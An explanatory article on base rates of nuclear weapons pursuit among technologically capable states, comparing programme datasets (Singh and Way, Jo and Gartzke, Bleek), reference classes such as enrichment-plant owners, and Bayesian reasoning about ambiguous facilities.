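# Base rates of weapons pursuit among technologically capable states

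## What a base rate of weapons pursuit is

Many states have had the means to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and fewer have tried to build one. The base rate of weapons pursuit is the share of capable states that have tried. Analysts need it when satellite images or trade records reveal a facility whose purpose they cannot tell. Suppose a government has built a uranium enrichment plant and says the plant will supply fuel for its power stations. That may be true, and the base rate gives analysts a starting estimate of how likely a weapons programme is before they know anything else about the state. Analysts could estimate a similar rate for the few states able to train the most advanced artificial intelligence models, though they would have far less history to draw on.

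The difficulty comes from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. Most power reactors need a few per cent of it and a bomb needs far more, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce either. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which can then go into new fuel or a weapon. Specialists abbreviate the two processes as ENR. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how ENR technology affects cooperation between states, starts from the doubt the technology creates about a government's intentions. Chemical and biological work leaves at least as much doubt, since a pesticide factory or a vaccine plant shares much of its equipment with a plant that makes weapons agents.

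A base rate is the share of a defined group, called the reference class, that has some property, before considering evidence about any particular member. The choice of group can change the rate a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from US mortality. Of the about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, a base rate of 0.87%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. The analyst considering the enrichment plant must likewise choose whether to compare with all states, all industrial states, or all states that have operated an enrichment plant. The last group looks most like the case at hand, but it is also the smallest, so one or two doubtful members can shift the share noticeably.

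### Capability, and the steps beyond it

A state has latent capability when it has the technical means to build a weapon but has not decided to build one. For nuclear weapons, this is usually called nuclear latency. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are current examples. All three can make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Fuhrmann (2026) writes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that few if any foreign observers think any of the three has a bomb project under way.

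Studies define "capable" differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, describe latency as the capacity to build nuclear weapons, while *Atomic Ambiguity* defines it more narrowly as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats latency as how quickly a state could build a weapon from its current position if it chose to. He separates this from self-sufficiency, meaning how far a state could get in the long run without foreign help, and complains that political scientists have often measured self-sufficiency and called it latency. Estimates of the time needed also vary. Outsiders often give Japan six months to a year, but according to Sagan, an internal Japanese government study reportedly arrived at three to five years because it assumed a warhead small enough to fit on a missile and the plants to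 support it.

Loose wording has inflated the number of capable states in public debate. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, but added that they would also need fissile material. Sagan traced how others repeated the remark without that condition. The Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace said 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. Anyone who divides the number of states that sought a bomb by a figure like that gets a base rate that is too low, because the figure includes states that have neither fissile material nor a plant to make it.

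The numerator also needs a definition. Scholars commonly divide progress toward a weapon into stages. Exploration is official study of whether to start a weapons programme. Pursuit is an organised state effort to obtain a weapon. Acquisition is having the weapon, and datasets on chemical and biological arms usually call it possession. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built their data on three such stages. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States lists them as exploring, pursuing and acquiring, with "not interested" before them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, uses nearly the same stages, but his last stage requires a weapon that the state can deliver.

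A state can move between rungs over time, and South Africa stood on all of them within twenty years. *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) gives the dates. Exploration began in 1971, when the minister of mines allowed the country's Atomic Energy Board to investigate nuclear explosive devices. Pursuit began in 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster instructed the board to develop a nuclear explosive capability and look for test sites. The first weapon followed in 1979. President F. W. de Klerk decided in November 1989 to stop making more, and in February 1990 he ordered officials to end the programme and dismantle the existing devices. South Africa had none left by July 1991, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. It kept a latent capability, however. Sagan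 notes that in 2002 the country still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection.

The step from exploration to pursuit is the hardest to code, because it depends on a decision that outsiders rarely see. Jo and Gartzke start the South African programme in 1971, but a stricter coder would start it with Vorster's instruction in 1974. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called off an explosives project in 1966, but a group of government scientists went on developing nuclear explosives from 1967 to 1971 anyway. Jo and Gartzke leave those years out because the government had not authorised the work. Sagan writes that Gamal Abdel Nasser started an Egyptian weapons programme in the 1960s but gave it little money or priority. Jo and Gartzke record no Egyptian programme, because Egypt never obtained the large reactors it needed to produce plutonium. Their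 reason concerns what Egypt managed to build, so a reader who wants to know how often governments *try* may prefer Sagan's version.

Some states hedge, deliberately keeping a weapons option open without deciding to build. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned in March 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had run reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade since the 1960s. Jo and Gartzke list two Yugoslav weapons programmes, one that ended in 1963 and one that began in 1982. Under the definition of pursuit above, Yugoslavia was not seeking the bomb in 1977. But Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts hedging among four strategies by which states pursue nuclear weapons, so a count on his terms could include states that a narrower one excludes.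 Other governments have not made up their minds. Sagan calls this "nuclear ambivalence" and warns against assuming that a government that wants the option has already chosen the weapon.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Even with the definitions fixed, "the base rate" can mean three different numbers. South Africa, for example, has no programme today but still counts as a state that once sought the bomb. Suppose 25 states have each had the means to build a weapon for forty years, and ten of them each ran one weapons programme that lasted twelve years. Researchers usually count such histories in state-years, where a state-year is one state observed for one year. This example has 1,000 state-years, with a programme under way in 120 of them.

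| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that ever sought a weapon | 10 of 25 states | 40% | Has a state of this kind ever tried? |
| Share seeking one at a given moment (average) | 120 of 1,000 state-years | 12% | Is a state of this kind trying now? |
| Annual start rate | 10 starts in 880 state-years without a programme | 1.1% | Will a state of this kind begin this year? |

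The analyst assessing the enrichment plant wants to know whether a weapons programme exists now, so the relevant figure is 12%. Starting from the share of such states that pursued a weapon at any time, four in ten, would make the initial probability more than three times too high. A government planning for the next decade needs the start rate. If that rate held steady at 1.1% a year, a state without a programme would have about an 11% chance of beginning one within ten years.

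The three numbers also depend on different things. If each of the ten programmes had lasted twenty-four years, the share of states seeking a weapon at a given moment would have doubled to 24%, the share that ever sought one would have stayed at 40%, and the start rate would have risen only slightly, to 1.3%. The share that ever sought a weapon depends on how long the states have been observed. For a fixed group of states it cannot fall over time, and a state that opened its first enrichment plant five years ago has had much less time to start a programme than one that opened its plant in 1960. This is one reason researchers who study proliferation statistically often prefer the start rate, which statisticians call a hazard. Singh and Way, for example, estimate hazard models. But a single start rate for the whole nuclear age hides any change from one period to the next.

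### From a base rate to a judgement about one state

A base rate is where a judgement begins. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, says how far evidence should move it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

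posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The American death figures illustrate the rule. For an American picked at random, the prior odds of dying in 2000 were 2.4 million to 272.6 million, or about 1 to 114. Suppose we then learn that the person was at least 75. About 57% of those who died that year were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 10 to 114, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of roughly 8%, so even with the odds of death ten times higher, the person was still very likely to survive the year.

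This is the same 8% that came from counting deaths among the over-75s directly, because the arithmetic gives the same result whether age defines the reference class or enters as evidence. Age can't do both in the same calculation, because it would be counted twice. Similarly, an analyst who takes the prior from states that have operated enrichment plants has already counted the plant, and needs further evidence, such as an undeclared site or purchases that make no sense for power generation, before raising the estimate. The likelihood ratio for that evidence depends on how often peaceful programmes, as well as weapons programmes, produce it. If both produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

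Every count behind such a prior is provisional because governments hide weapons programmes, and undiscovered programmes are missing from the datasets, which lowers the rate. Counting ambiguous activity as pursuit can raise it. Where they can, Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year in which a country's highest decision-maker authorised it. For states outside the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. They therefore date Iran's programme from 1974, when the country set up an atomic energy organisation and obtained a ten-year fuel contract with the United States, although a purely civilian programme could have begun in the same way. This coding introduces some circularity, because an analyst who takes a prior from data that treat ambiguous activity as pursuit will lean towards reading ambiguous activity as pursuit.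 Dates can also be inconsistent within one document. Jo and Gartzke's entry on Yugoslavia dates the start of the first programme to 1948 in the heading and 1953 in the text beneath it. Bleek deals with the problem by printing plausible alternative codings next to his own and noting where other scholars differ, so that readers can recount with different choices and see how much the rate changes.

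## Lists of nuclear weapons programmes

Researchers counting the states that have sought nuclear weapons usually start from an existing list. Singh and Way published one in 2004, Jo and Gartzke documented another in 2006, and Bleek published his in 2017. The compilers largely agree about which states acquired nuclear weapons. They disagree mostly about states that tried and failed, or that may never have tried, and such states make up between two-fifths and half of any count of pursuit.

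### What each list counts

Singh and Way sort each state's history into exploration, pursuit and acquisition, and have revised their dates as new evidence came out. Way and Weeks (2012) print the revised dates, which cover 1945 to 2009, in *Making it Personal*. By this dating, 25 states at least explored nuclear weapons, 19 pursued them and ten acquired them. The 19 include the United States, which got its first bomb in 1945. Six states explored nuclear weapons but did not pursue them: Algeria, Indonesia, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia.

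Jo and Gartzke have no separate category for exploration. They record only whether a state had a weapons programme in a given year and whether it had a weapon, so they must classify a government that merely studied the option as either having a programme or not. Their list begins with the British and German programmes of 1941 and runs to 2002. It contains 21 states, nine of which obtained weapons. India, Iran and Yugoslavia each appear twice because their programmes stopped and restarted, which makes 24 programmes. North Korea counts as a state without weapons only because the codebook dates from September 2006, a month before the first North Korean test.

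Jo and Gartzke count a state as having a nuclear weapon once it has the necessary components ready to assemble, even if it has not tested one. On that basis they date Israel's arsenal from 1966. For Pakistan they use 1987, when the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan strongly hinted that his country could build a bomb. They date the start of Israel's pursuit to 1955. Singh and Way place both Israeli dates three years later, with pursuit starting in 1958 and the first weapon in 1969, so both lists give Israel eleven years of pursuit.

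In his 2017 paper, Bleek goes back to the late 1930s and gives reasons and documents for each date. He finds that 31 states at least explored a weapons programme and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. In an earlier book chapter, *Why Do States Proliferate?* (2010), he analysed exploration, pursuit and acquisition statistically and argued for using such analysis to make forecasts.

| List | Period | At least explored | Launched a programme | Acquired weapons |
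|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way, revised | 1945–2009 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Jo and Gartzke | 1941–2002 | no such stage | 21 | 9 |
| Bleek | late 1930s–2017 | 31 | 16 or 17 | 10 |

Sources differ on whether Bleek's paper counts 16 or 17 programmes. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper jointly with the Middlebury Institute, gives 17 in its summary. Middlebury's James Martin Center reposted that summary in June 2017, eleven days after it first appeared, and its copy gives 16. Gudbergsdottir also gives 16 in a Middlebury news story and credits the figures to the paper's introduction. Sixteen is therefore the better-supported figure for the paper as first published. The Belfer Center may have changed its page later, perhaps to correct a mistake, but neither institution names the state that accounts for the difference. The share of exploring states that went on to launch a programme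 is 52% if the count is 16 and 55% if it is 17.

Security scholars have also converged on a count of about seventeen dedicated weapons projects. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* charts how long such projects ran before they produced a bomb or governments shut them down, leaving the outcome of Iran's project open. The article acknowledges disputes about particular countries but reports that the general patterns hold under other codings. This lends some support to findings about how long projects last, but it doesn't establish which states belong on the list.

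Without the ten states that succeeded, Bleek's list has six or seven failed or unfinished programmes, Singh and Way's has nine, and Jo and Gartzke's has eleven if North Korea is counted as a success. Disagreement about failures is to be expected, because most states that build a bomb eventually test it, whereas an abandoned effort may leave only committee papers and a half-finished plant. The choice of list also affects the apparent success rate, which is 63% on Bleek's list (ten of 16 programmes) and 48% on Jo and Gartzke's (ten of 21).

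### States on one list and not the other

The lists of Jo and Gartzke and of Singh and Way are easiest to compare after 1945, without the wartime programmes of Germany and Japan. On the revised dates, each list then has 19 states that pursued or acquired a weapon, although Way and Weeks describe Singh and Way's coding as a bit more expansive. Sixteen states appear on both lists. Jo and Gartzke also include Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania, while Singh and Way also include Australia, Egypt and Libya.

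| State | Programme, Jo and Gartzke | Pursuit, Singh and Way revised |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1946–69 | none; exploration 1946–69 |
| Yugoslavia | 1953–63 and 1982–87 | none; exploration 1954–65 and 1974–88 |
| Romania | 1981–89 | none; exploration 1985–90 |
| Australia | none | 1961–73 |
| Egypt | none | 1965–74 |
| Libya | none | 1970–2003 |
| India | 1964–65 and 1972–87 | 1964–87 |
| Iran | 1974–78 and from 1984 | from 1985 |
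| Iraq | 1973–2002 | 1982–95 |
| Argentina | 1976–90 | 1978–90 |

The two lists give the same dates for Sweden. Jo and Gartzke date the programme from 1946, when the country's defence research institute started gathering resources for it, to 1969, just before Sweden ratified the NPT. Singh and Way classify the same 24 years as exploration. They disagree about how much organised work a state can do before it counts as pursuing a weapon, so new documents about the dates would not settle the disagreement.

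Singh and Way's coding of Yugoslavia is harder to defend. Jo and Gartzke date its first programme from a 1953 official document that named atomic weapons as one of two goals of the country's nuclear work. They date another from 1982, when Admiral Branko Mamula became defence secretary and a dedicated weapons effort called Program A began. It ran until July 1987. If that description is right, Program A went beyond studying the option, and "exploration" is too weak a label. Romania's effort in the 1980s included plutonium extraction facilities outside IAEA monitoring, but Jo and Gartzke themselves call the programme nascent. A new government ended it after Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989.

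Jo and Gartzke exclude Australia because its nuclear weapons work in the 1950s was part of a British project. That reason doesn't apply to the years in dispute, because Singh and Way count Australia's work in the 1950s only as exploration and date its pursuit of a weapon from 1961. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date Australia's first programme from 1956 to 1961, so in their account Australia abandoned a programme in the same year that Singh and Way say pursuit began.

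Singh and Way gave Egypt a pursuit phase only when they revised their dates. Jo and Gartzke leave Egypt out because it never obtained the reactors it needed. They give no reason for omitting Libya, although Singh and Way have it pursuing a bomb for 34 years. Libya's effort ended in 2003, a year after Jo and Gartzke's data stop, and it probably belongs on their list when the list is used today.

The differences between Jo and Gartzke's list and Singh and Way's nearly cancel in the total. For 1946 to 2002, Jo and Gartzke's dates give 243 state-years with a programme but no weapon, and Singh and Way's give 235, about 3% fewer. The choice between the two lists therefore hardly affects the worldwide share of state-years spent in pursuit.

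The choice of list matters much more when a base rate is taken from a small group of states. Way and Weeks compared personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the whole state, with all other governments. Using Jo and Gartzke's dates, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years and other regimes in about 2.7%. Using Singh and Way's dates, the figures were 7% and 2.1%, so the personalist rate was more than three times as high instead of twice as high. Replacing democratic Sweden with Muammar Gaddafi's Libya on the list raises the personalist rate and lowers the rate for other regimes.

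### How coding rules move the dates

Some of the largest differences concern states that both lists include. Jo and Gartzke give Iraq 30 years with a programme, while Singh and Way give it 14. Jo and Gartzke begin in 1973, when Iraq started negotiating to buy reactors from France, and continue to the end of their data. The early start follows from their rule about a noticeable increase in nuclear activity. Such an increase includes building or buying any reactor except a small one for basic research, and building plants to mill or enrich uranium or to reprocess plutonium. A state can therefore enter the list by buying a power reactor, even though many states with no interest in weapons have bought them.

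The rule also treats states unequally, because Jo and Gartzke don't need it for the five recognised nuclear powers, which left reasonably reliable records of their decisions. In other states, visible construction or purchases may come before a weapons decision or happen without one, so the rule tends to lengthen the recorded programmes of the states about which least is known. For example, Jo and Gartzke count Iran's nuclear expansion under the Shah from 1974 to 1978 as a weapons programme, whereas Singh and Way classify Iran as exploring weapons from 1976 and pursuing them from 1985.

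India's dates depend on whether a coder follows the government's decisions or the scientists' work. Jo and Gartzke leave out the unauthorised work of the late 1960s, so they record two programmes. The first began in late 1964, when Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised a project on underground nuclear explosives, and the second in 1972, when Indira Gandhi authorised a new one. Together they total 18 years of pursuit before India had weapons in 1988. If the unauthorised work counts, India had one continuous 24-year programme from 1964 to 1988, the dates in Singh and Way's list.

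The end date also depends on what counts as acquiring a weapon. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke count it as having weapons only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. A coder who treated the 1974 explosion as acquisition and kept Jo and Gartzke's other dates would find four years of pursuit, in 1964, 1965, 1972 and 1973. The start date is also open to question, since Shastri tried to keep the project "peaceful". The same events can thus yield four, 18 or 24 years of pursuit, and either one start or two, which affects an annual start rate. India counts as having sought a bomb under all of these choices, so the share of states that ever tried varies least of the three rates.

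Dates can also change when someone copies them. Way and Weeks print Jo and Gartzke's dates beside Singh and Way's, but their copy differs from Jo and Gartzke's codebook in several places. It leaves out Argentina, treats the interrupted Indian and Iranian programmes as continuous, starts South Korea's programme in 1972 instead of 1971, and shortens Taiwan's from ten years to one. Way and Weeks mention only two changes, both for other reasons, to the entries for North Korea and Iraq. The other differences may come from a different version of the data or may be mistakes. Researchers who need Jo and Gartzke's codings should take them from the codebook.

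### Bias in the sources

Montgomery and Sagan (2009) reviewed statistical research on proliferation in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*. They complained that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that scholars rarely tested their findings thoroughly with other codings. They used the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on ready-made datasets. Ambiguous dates alone might do little harm to a count, since some would be too early and others too late, but errors mostly in one direction would be more serious.

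Secrecy lowers the count. Singh and Way, for example, revised their data using information that became available after their 2004 article, and their most significant change was to record Egypt as having pursued a weapon from 1965 to 1974. More such revisions are likely as governments open their archives, though archives can also show that a suspected programme was harmless.

Nuclear historians may instead push the count up. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, studied American proliferation experts since the 1960s and argued that they maintain a biased reading of history, which limits the policies that governments consider. A coder who learns the history from experts whose job is to watch for proliferation will probably find more of it. This concern applies to Jo and Gartzke, whose bibliography lists only works in English, most of them from American publishers. Their entry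 for Romania relies on a single handbook from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, and they date North Korea's programme from construction reported in a 1982 CIA document.

Reliance on American sources need not inflate the total, however. Washington watches some states much more closely than others, and close attention produces suspicions as well as facts. An English-speaking coder could more easily miss quiet efforts by friendly states, or efforts recorded mainly in Dutch or Norwegian. Jo and Gartzke note that a 2002 list by the political scientist Ariel Levite includes many states missing from theirs. It has Austria, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland among those that "tried but gave up". Adding every state on Levite's list that Jo and Gartzke leave out would raise their total from 21 to 34. Three of the additions, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine,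 don't belong in a count of pursuit, because they inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. Several of the others may only have explored the option. Still, the European names suggest that bias could affect *which* states appear on a list more than how many. The base rate might then be too high for American adversaries and too low for American allies.

Argentina may be on the lists largely because of American suspicion. Jo and Gartzke date the start of its programme to 1976, when the military junta put a navy captain in charge of the atomic energy commission. They also cite decisions in 1978 to build a reprocessing plant and to begin a secret enrichment plant. Monteiro and Debs include Argentina among their cases but argue that it mainly wanted national autonomy and never aimed at a weapon. In 1973 it bought a Canadian reactor and turned down a German offer that included advanced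 centrifuge technology. That choice would have been odd for a government that wanted a bomb. Argentina began enriching uranium in secret after new American laws in 1977 and 1978 cut off supplies of enriched uranium to countries outside the non-proliferation regime. The enrichment plant, revealed in 1983, was working towards 20% enrichment, which is well below the 90% needed for a weapon and consistent with plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

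On this account, American pressure helped to produce the secret plant that American officials then saw as a threat. The reactor purchase is little evidence of what the junta wanted, because it came three years before the junta took power, and a state can enrich uranium further once it has a working plant. But a secret plant is weaker evidence of a weapons programme when a supplier has just cut off the state's fuel. Monteiro and Debs describe Brazil's motives in much the same way. If they are right about both countries, the number of states that pursued or acquired a weapon after 1945 falls from 19 to 17 on either list.

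Researchers have answered part of the criticism, Montgomery and Sagan's complaint about alternative codings, for some findings by repeating the analyses with different codings. Way and Weeks repeated all of theirs with both sets of dates and still found personalist regimes more likely to seek weapons. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* replaces Singh and Way's codings with Bleek's in a study of American intelligence forecasts from 1957 to 1966. The patterns were similar, with 75.3% of the forecasts correct and accuracy improving markedly in the 1960s.

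Comparing the lists does less to answer the worry about sources. Singh and Way coded their dates independently of Jo and Gartzke, but both teams may have relied on the same histories. If a civilian project is wrongly described as a weapons programme in those histories, or a programme is missing from them, both lists may contain the error, and swapping one for the other will not reveal it. Finding such an error takes evidence from outside those histories, such as the Argentine sources used to argue that Argentina never wanted the bomb.

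## How many states with nuclear capability sought the bomb

About three in five of the states that have ever run an enrichment or reprocessing plant have sought a nuclear weapon, compared with about one in ten of all states. For both shares, the number of states that sought a weapon comes from lists of weapons programmes. The lists have similar totals, so the difference between the shares comes from the number of states counted as capable.

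### Industry as a measure of capability

In 1984, the political scientist Stephen Meyer made a pioneering count of the states with the latent capability to build nuclear weapons. He checked each country for ten things that a bomb project would need, including uranium deposits, steel, nitric acid and a large enough electricity supply. He had no direct figures for nuclear engineers or for specialists in explosives and electronics, so he inferred them from other activities. He counted a country as having the engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and the specialists if it made or assembled cars and also made radios or televisions. According to Sagan, Meyer concluded that 34 states had the latent capability in 1982.

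Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data to 1992 and counted 48 states. Much of the increase came from Stoll's assumption that any country could buy uranium on the world market after 1970, whereas Meyer had required a country to have its own. Jo and Gartzke later reduced the list of requirements to seven yes-or-no items: uranium, metallurgy, chemical engineering, nitric acid production, nuclear engineering, electronics and explosives, and electricity. A state gets one point for each, so scores run from zero to seven. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the top score in 2001. All four had operated research reactors, but none had a nuclear power station or any means of making fissile material.

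The same scale puts some advanced states too low. North Korea fell short of a full score in 2001 because it seemed to lack chemical engineers, nitric acid production and explosives specialists. It had already separated plutonium from reactor fuel, and it tested a bomb five years later. Sagan notes that Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea, and that Egypt scored higher than South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Jo and Gartzke report that their index correlates at 0.987 with Meyer's and at 0.910 with Stoll's. This agreement is weak evidence that the indexes are accurate, because all three infer nuclear skill from the same proxies.

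Errors like these can distort a base rate, because a state may be counted in the numerator but not the denominator. Stoll's list of 48 capable states omits North Korea, which was already seeking a bomb in 1992. Dividing the 19 pursuing states on Singh and Way's list by Stoll's 48 gives 40%, but at least one of the 19, North Korea, is not among the 48.

Bradley Smith and William Spaniel have since built a statistical index of nuclear proficiency. They treat proficiency as something that can't be observed directly and estimate it from many activities that can. An activity counts for more if it separates advanced states from the rest, so a car factory can count for less than a reactor. Each estimate has a margin of error. This method improves on adding up points, but it places each state on a continuous scale, so an analyst who wants a base rate still has to decide where capability begins.

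### Enrichment and reprocessing plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach took a more direct approach and counted enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants. Making fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb, so a state with a plant that can make it is much closer to a weapon than a state with only steel and fertiliser works. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to attempt ENR. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for each country. They included a plant in the dataset if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued one.

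This left 31 countries and 241 plants for the period from 1939 to 2012. Ten of the 31 countries (32%) went on to build nuclear weapons. Twenty-two (71%) had at least one plant with a military purpose, and 21 (68%) built at least one in secret. The number of countries with a working plant has stayed fairly constant since the early 1970s. The peak came in 1987, when 22 countries were running a total of 99 plants.

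The 71% figure is not a base rate of weapons pursuit, because it rests on a looser test than the lists of weapons programmes use. Fuhrmann and Tkach come close to presenting it as one when they write that the 22 countries behind it built their plants at least partly to be able to make bombs, but their coding rule requires less than that. They count a plant as military if sources tie it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces helped to build or run it. A navy that enriches uranium for submarine reactors would meet the last condition without wanting a bomb. A country also counts among the 22 if it had just one military plant at any time in seven decades.

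Secrecy is a better sign that a state wanted the bomb than capability alone. Fuhrmann and Tkach say that every state that built a plant secretly arguably had a dedicated weapons programme, though they acknowledge that scholars still debate how much some of these states wanted the bomb. A government may also hide a plant because it fears losing foreign supplies, as the Argentine case suggests.

The dataset also sets no minimum plant size. Even a laboratory that can separate only tiny amounts of plutonium makes a state latent, and laboratories account for 40% of the plants. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020) objects that a state can own a plant without mastering the technology. Iraq and Libya both count as latent, and both failed to build a bomb. The article instead scores a country's whole fuel cycle. It argues that the risk of proliferation is greatest at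 middling levels of development, because countries below that range cannot build a weapon and countries that pass through it without building one are unlikely to do so later. The article describes its supporting analysis as preliminary. Part of the pattern would also appear even if governments' motives never changed, since the states most eager for a bomb tend to get one, and so leave the unarmed group, before their civilian industry matures. But if the argument is right, a single share for all ENR states averages some states at high risk with others at very low risk.

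Fuhrmann and Tkach anticipated the complaint about plant size. They recorded whether each plant was a laboratory, a pilot plant (a small forerunner of an industrial one) or a commercial plant, so other researchers can exclude the laboratories. But doing so could leave out plants that matter to a weapons program. In the late 1970s, American officials worried that a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant sold by Italy would help Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons.

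### The share in each reference class

Calculating the share correctly requires knowing which states are in the dataset as well as how many. McKinney (2019), in *Reactive Latency*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, lists them with the years in which each had a plant before it had a bomb. Her table has 32 states, although her text says 31, as the original article does. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) also counts 32, so the extra state may come from a later revision of the data. Including it changes the shares below by about two percentage points at most.

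The next table matches the states on two lists of weapons programmes to four reference classes. The figure for all states comes from Jo and Gartzke's data on industrial capability, which cover 192 countries. Every state in McKinney's table should also belong to the research-reactor class, because Fuhrmann and Tkach looked for ENR plants only in countries with a research reactor.

| Reference class | States | Sought a weapon, Jo and Gartzke | Sought a weapon, Singh and Way | Built a weapon |
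|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 192 | 21 (11%) | 19 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Built a research reactor | 69 | 21 (30%) | 19 (28%) | 10 (14%) |
| Ran an ENR plant of any size | 32 | 21 (66%) | 19 (59%) | 10 (31%) |
| Ran an ENR plant larger than a laboratory | 22 | 16 (73%) | 14 (64%) | 10 (45%) |

States with enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) capability are about six times as likely to have sought a weapon as states overall. Having a research reactor is a much weaker sign of interest in weapons, since many developing countries, including Jamaica, have one. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that states with civilian nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than states without them.

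All the states on both lists ran an ENR plant at some time, so dividing totals happens to give the right answer in the first three rows. In the last row, it gives 86% (19 of 22), but the true share is 64% (14 of 22), because five of Singh and Way's 19 states (Australia, Egypt, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan) never had a plant larger than a laboratory. Dividing totals also gives the wrong share if the numerator includes exploration, because Indonesia and Switzerland explored nuclear weapons without running an ENR plant.

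Jo and Gartzke's shares are higher only because their list includes the wartime programmes of Germany and Japan, which ended about two decades before either country had an ENR plant. Without those programmes, the shares on the two lists are identical in every row. In the last row the states are also the same, because the six states that appear on only one of the lists after 1945 all had only laboratories. The choice of list therefore matters little when assessing a state with a pilot or commercial plant, but it matters a good deal for a state with only a laboratory.

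The share is higher under looser definitions of a weapons programme. Whitlark and Mehta name only five latent states that never had one: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. They count 17 others that had a programme at some time without joining the nuclear club and ten that joined it, for a total of 27 out of 32, or 84%. If their 32 states are the ones in McKinney's table, the 17 must include Algeria, Italy and Norway, which are on neither list of states that pursued a weapon. Bleek counts only 16 or 17 launched programmes, which would put the share at about half even if all of those states had an ENR plant. The range from about 50% to 84% comes almost entirely from how much activity scholars require before they call it a programme.

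Leaving out laboratories raises the share of states that sought a weapon only slightly, from 59% to 64% on Singh and Way's list, but raises the share that built one from 31% to 45%. The size of a state's plants therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it built a weapon than to whether it sought one. That is partly true by construction, since making enough material for a bomb usually takes more than a laboratory.

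### Whether the plant or the programme came first

Governments often wanted the bomb first and built an enrichment plant to get it, so a share of 59% does not mean that owning a plant leads three in five governments to want a bomb. Britain began its weapons programme in 1941, and McKinney dates its first ENR plant to 1952. China began its programme in 1956 and had a plant in 1958. Pakistan began in 1972 and had its first plant a year later.

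Comparing Jo and Gartzke's starting dates with the first year of any ENR plant in McKinney's table sorts the 32 states into five groups.

| Order of events | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Programme under way when the first plant opened | Brazil, Britain, China, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, Romania, Sweden, Taiwan, Yugoslavia | 10 |
| Programme over before the first plant opened | Germany, Japan, South Korea | 3 |
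| Programme and plant in the same year | India, Iran | 2 |
| Plant first, programme later | Argentina, France, North Korea, South Africa, Soviet Union, United States | 6 |
| Plant but no programme | Algeria, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czech Republic, Egypt, Italy, Libya, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |

Capability clearly came first in 17 states, the last two groups together. Six of the 17 later started a weapons programme, which is 35%.

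Even that share is probably too high an estimate of how often having a plant leads a government to start a weapons programme. The American and Soviet plants in the data date from 1941, and both countries had weapons programmes within two years. These plants were wartime laboratories that had little in common with a modern fuel industry. Without the two superpowers, the share is four of 15, or 27%. Two of those four cases are also doubtful. Monteiro and Debs argue that Argentina never aimed at a weapon, and Jo and Gartzke acknowledge that nobody knows exactly when North Korea made its decision. The clearest cases of capability coming first are France, which had a plant in 1949 and a programme in 1954, and South Africa, which had a plant in 1967 and a programme in 1971.

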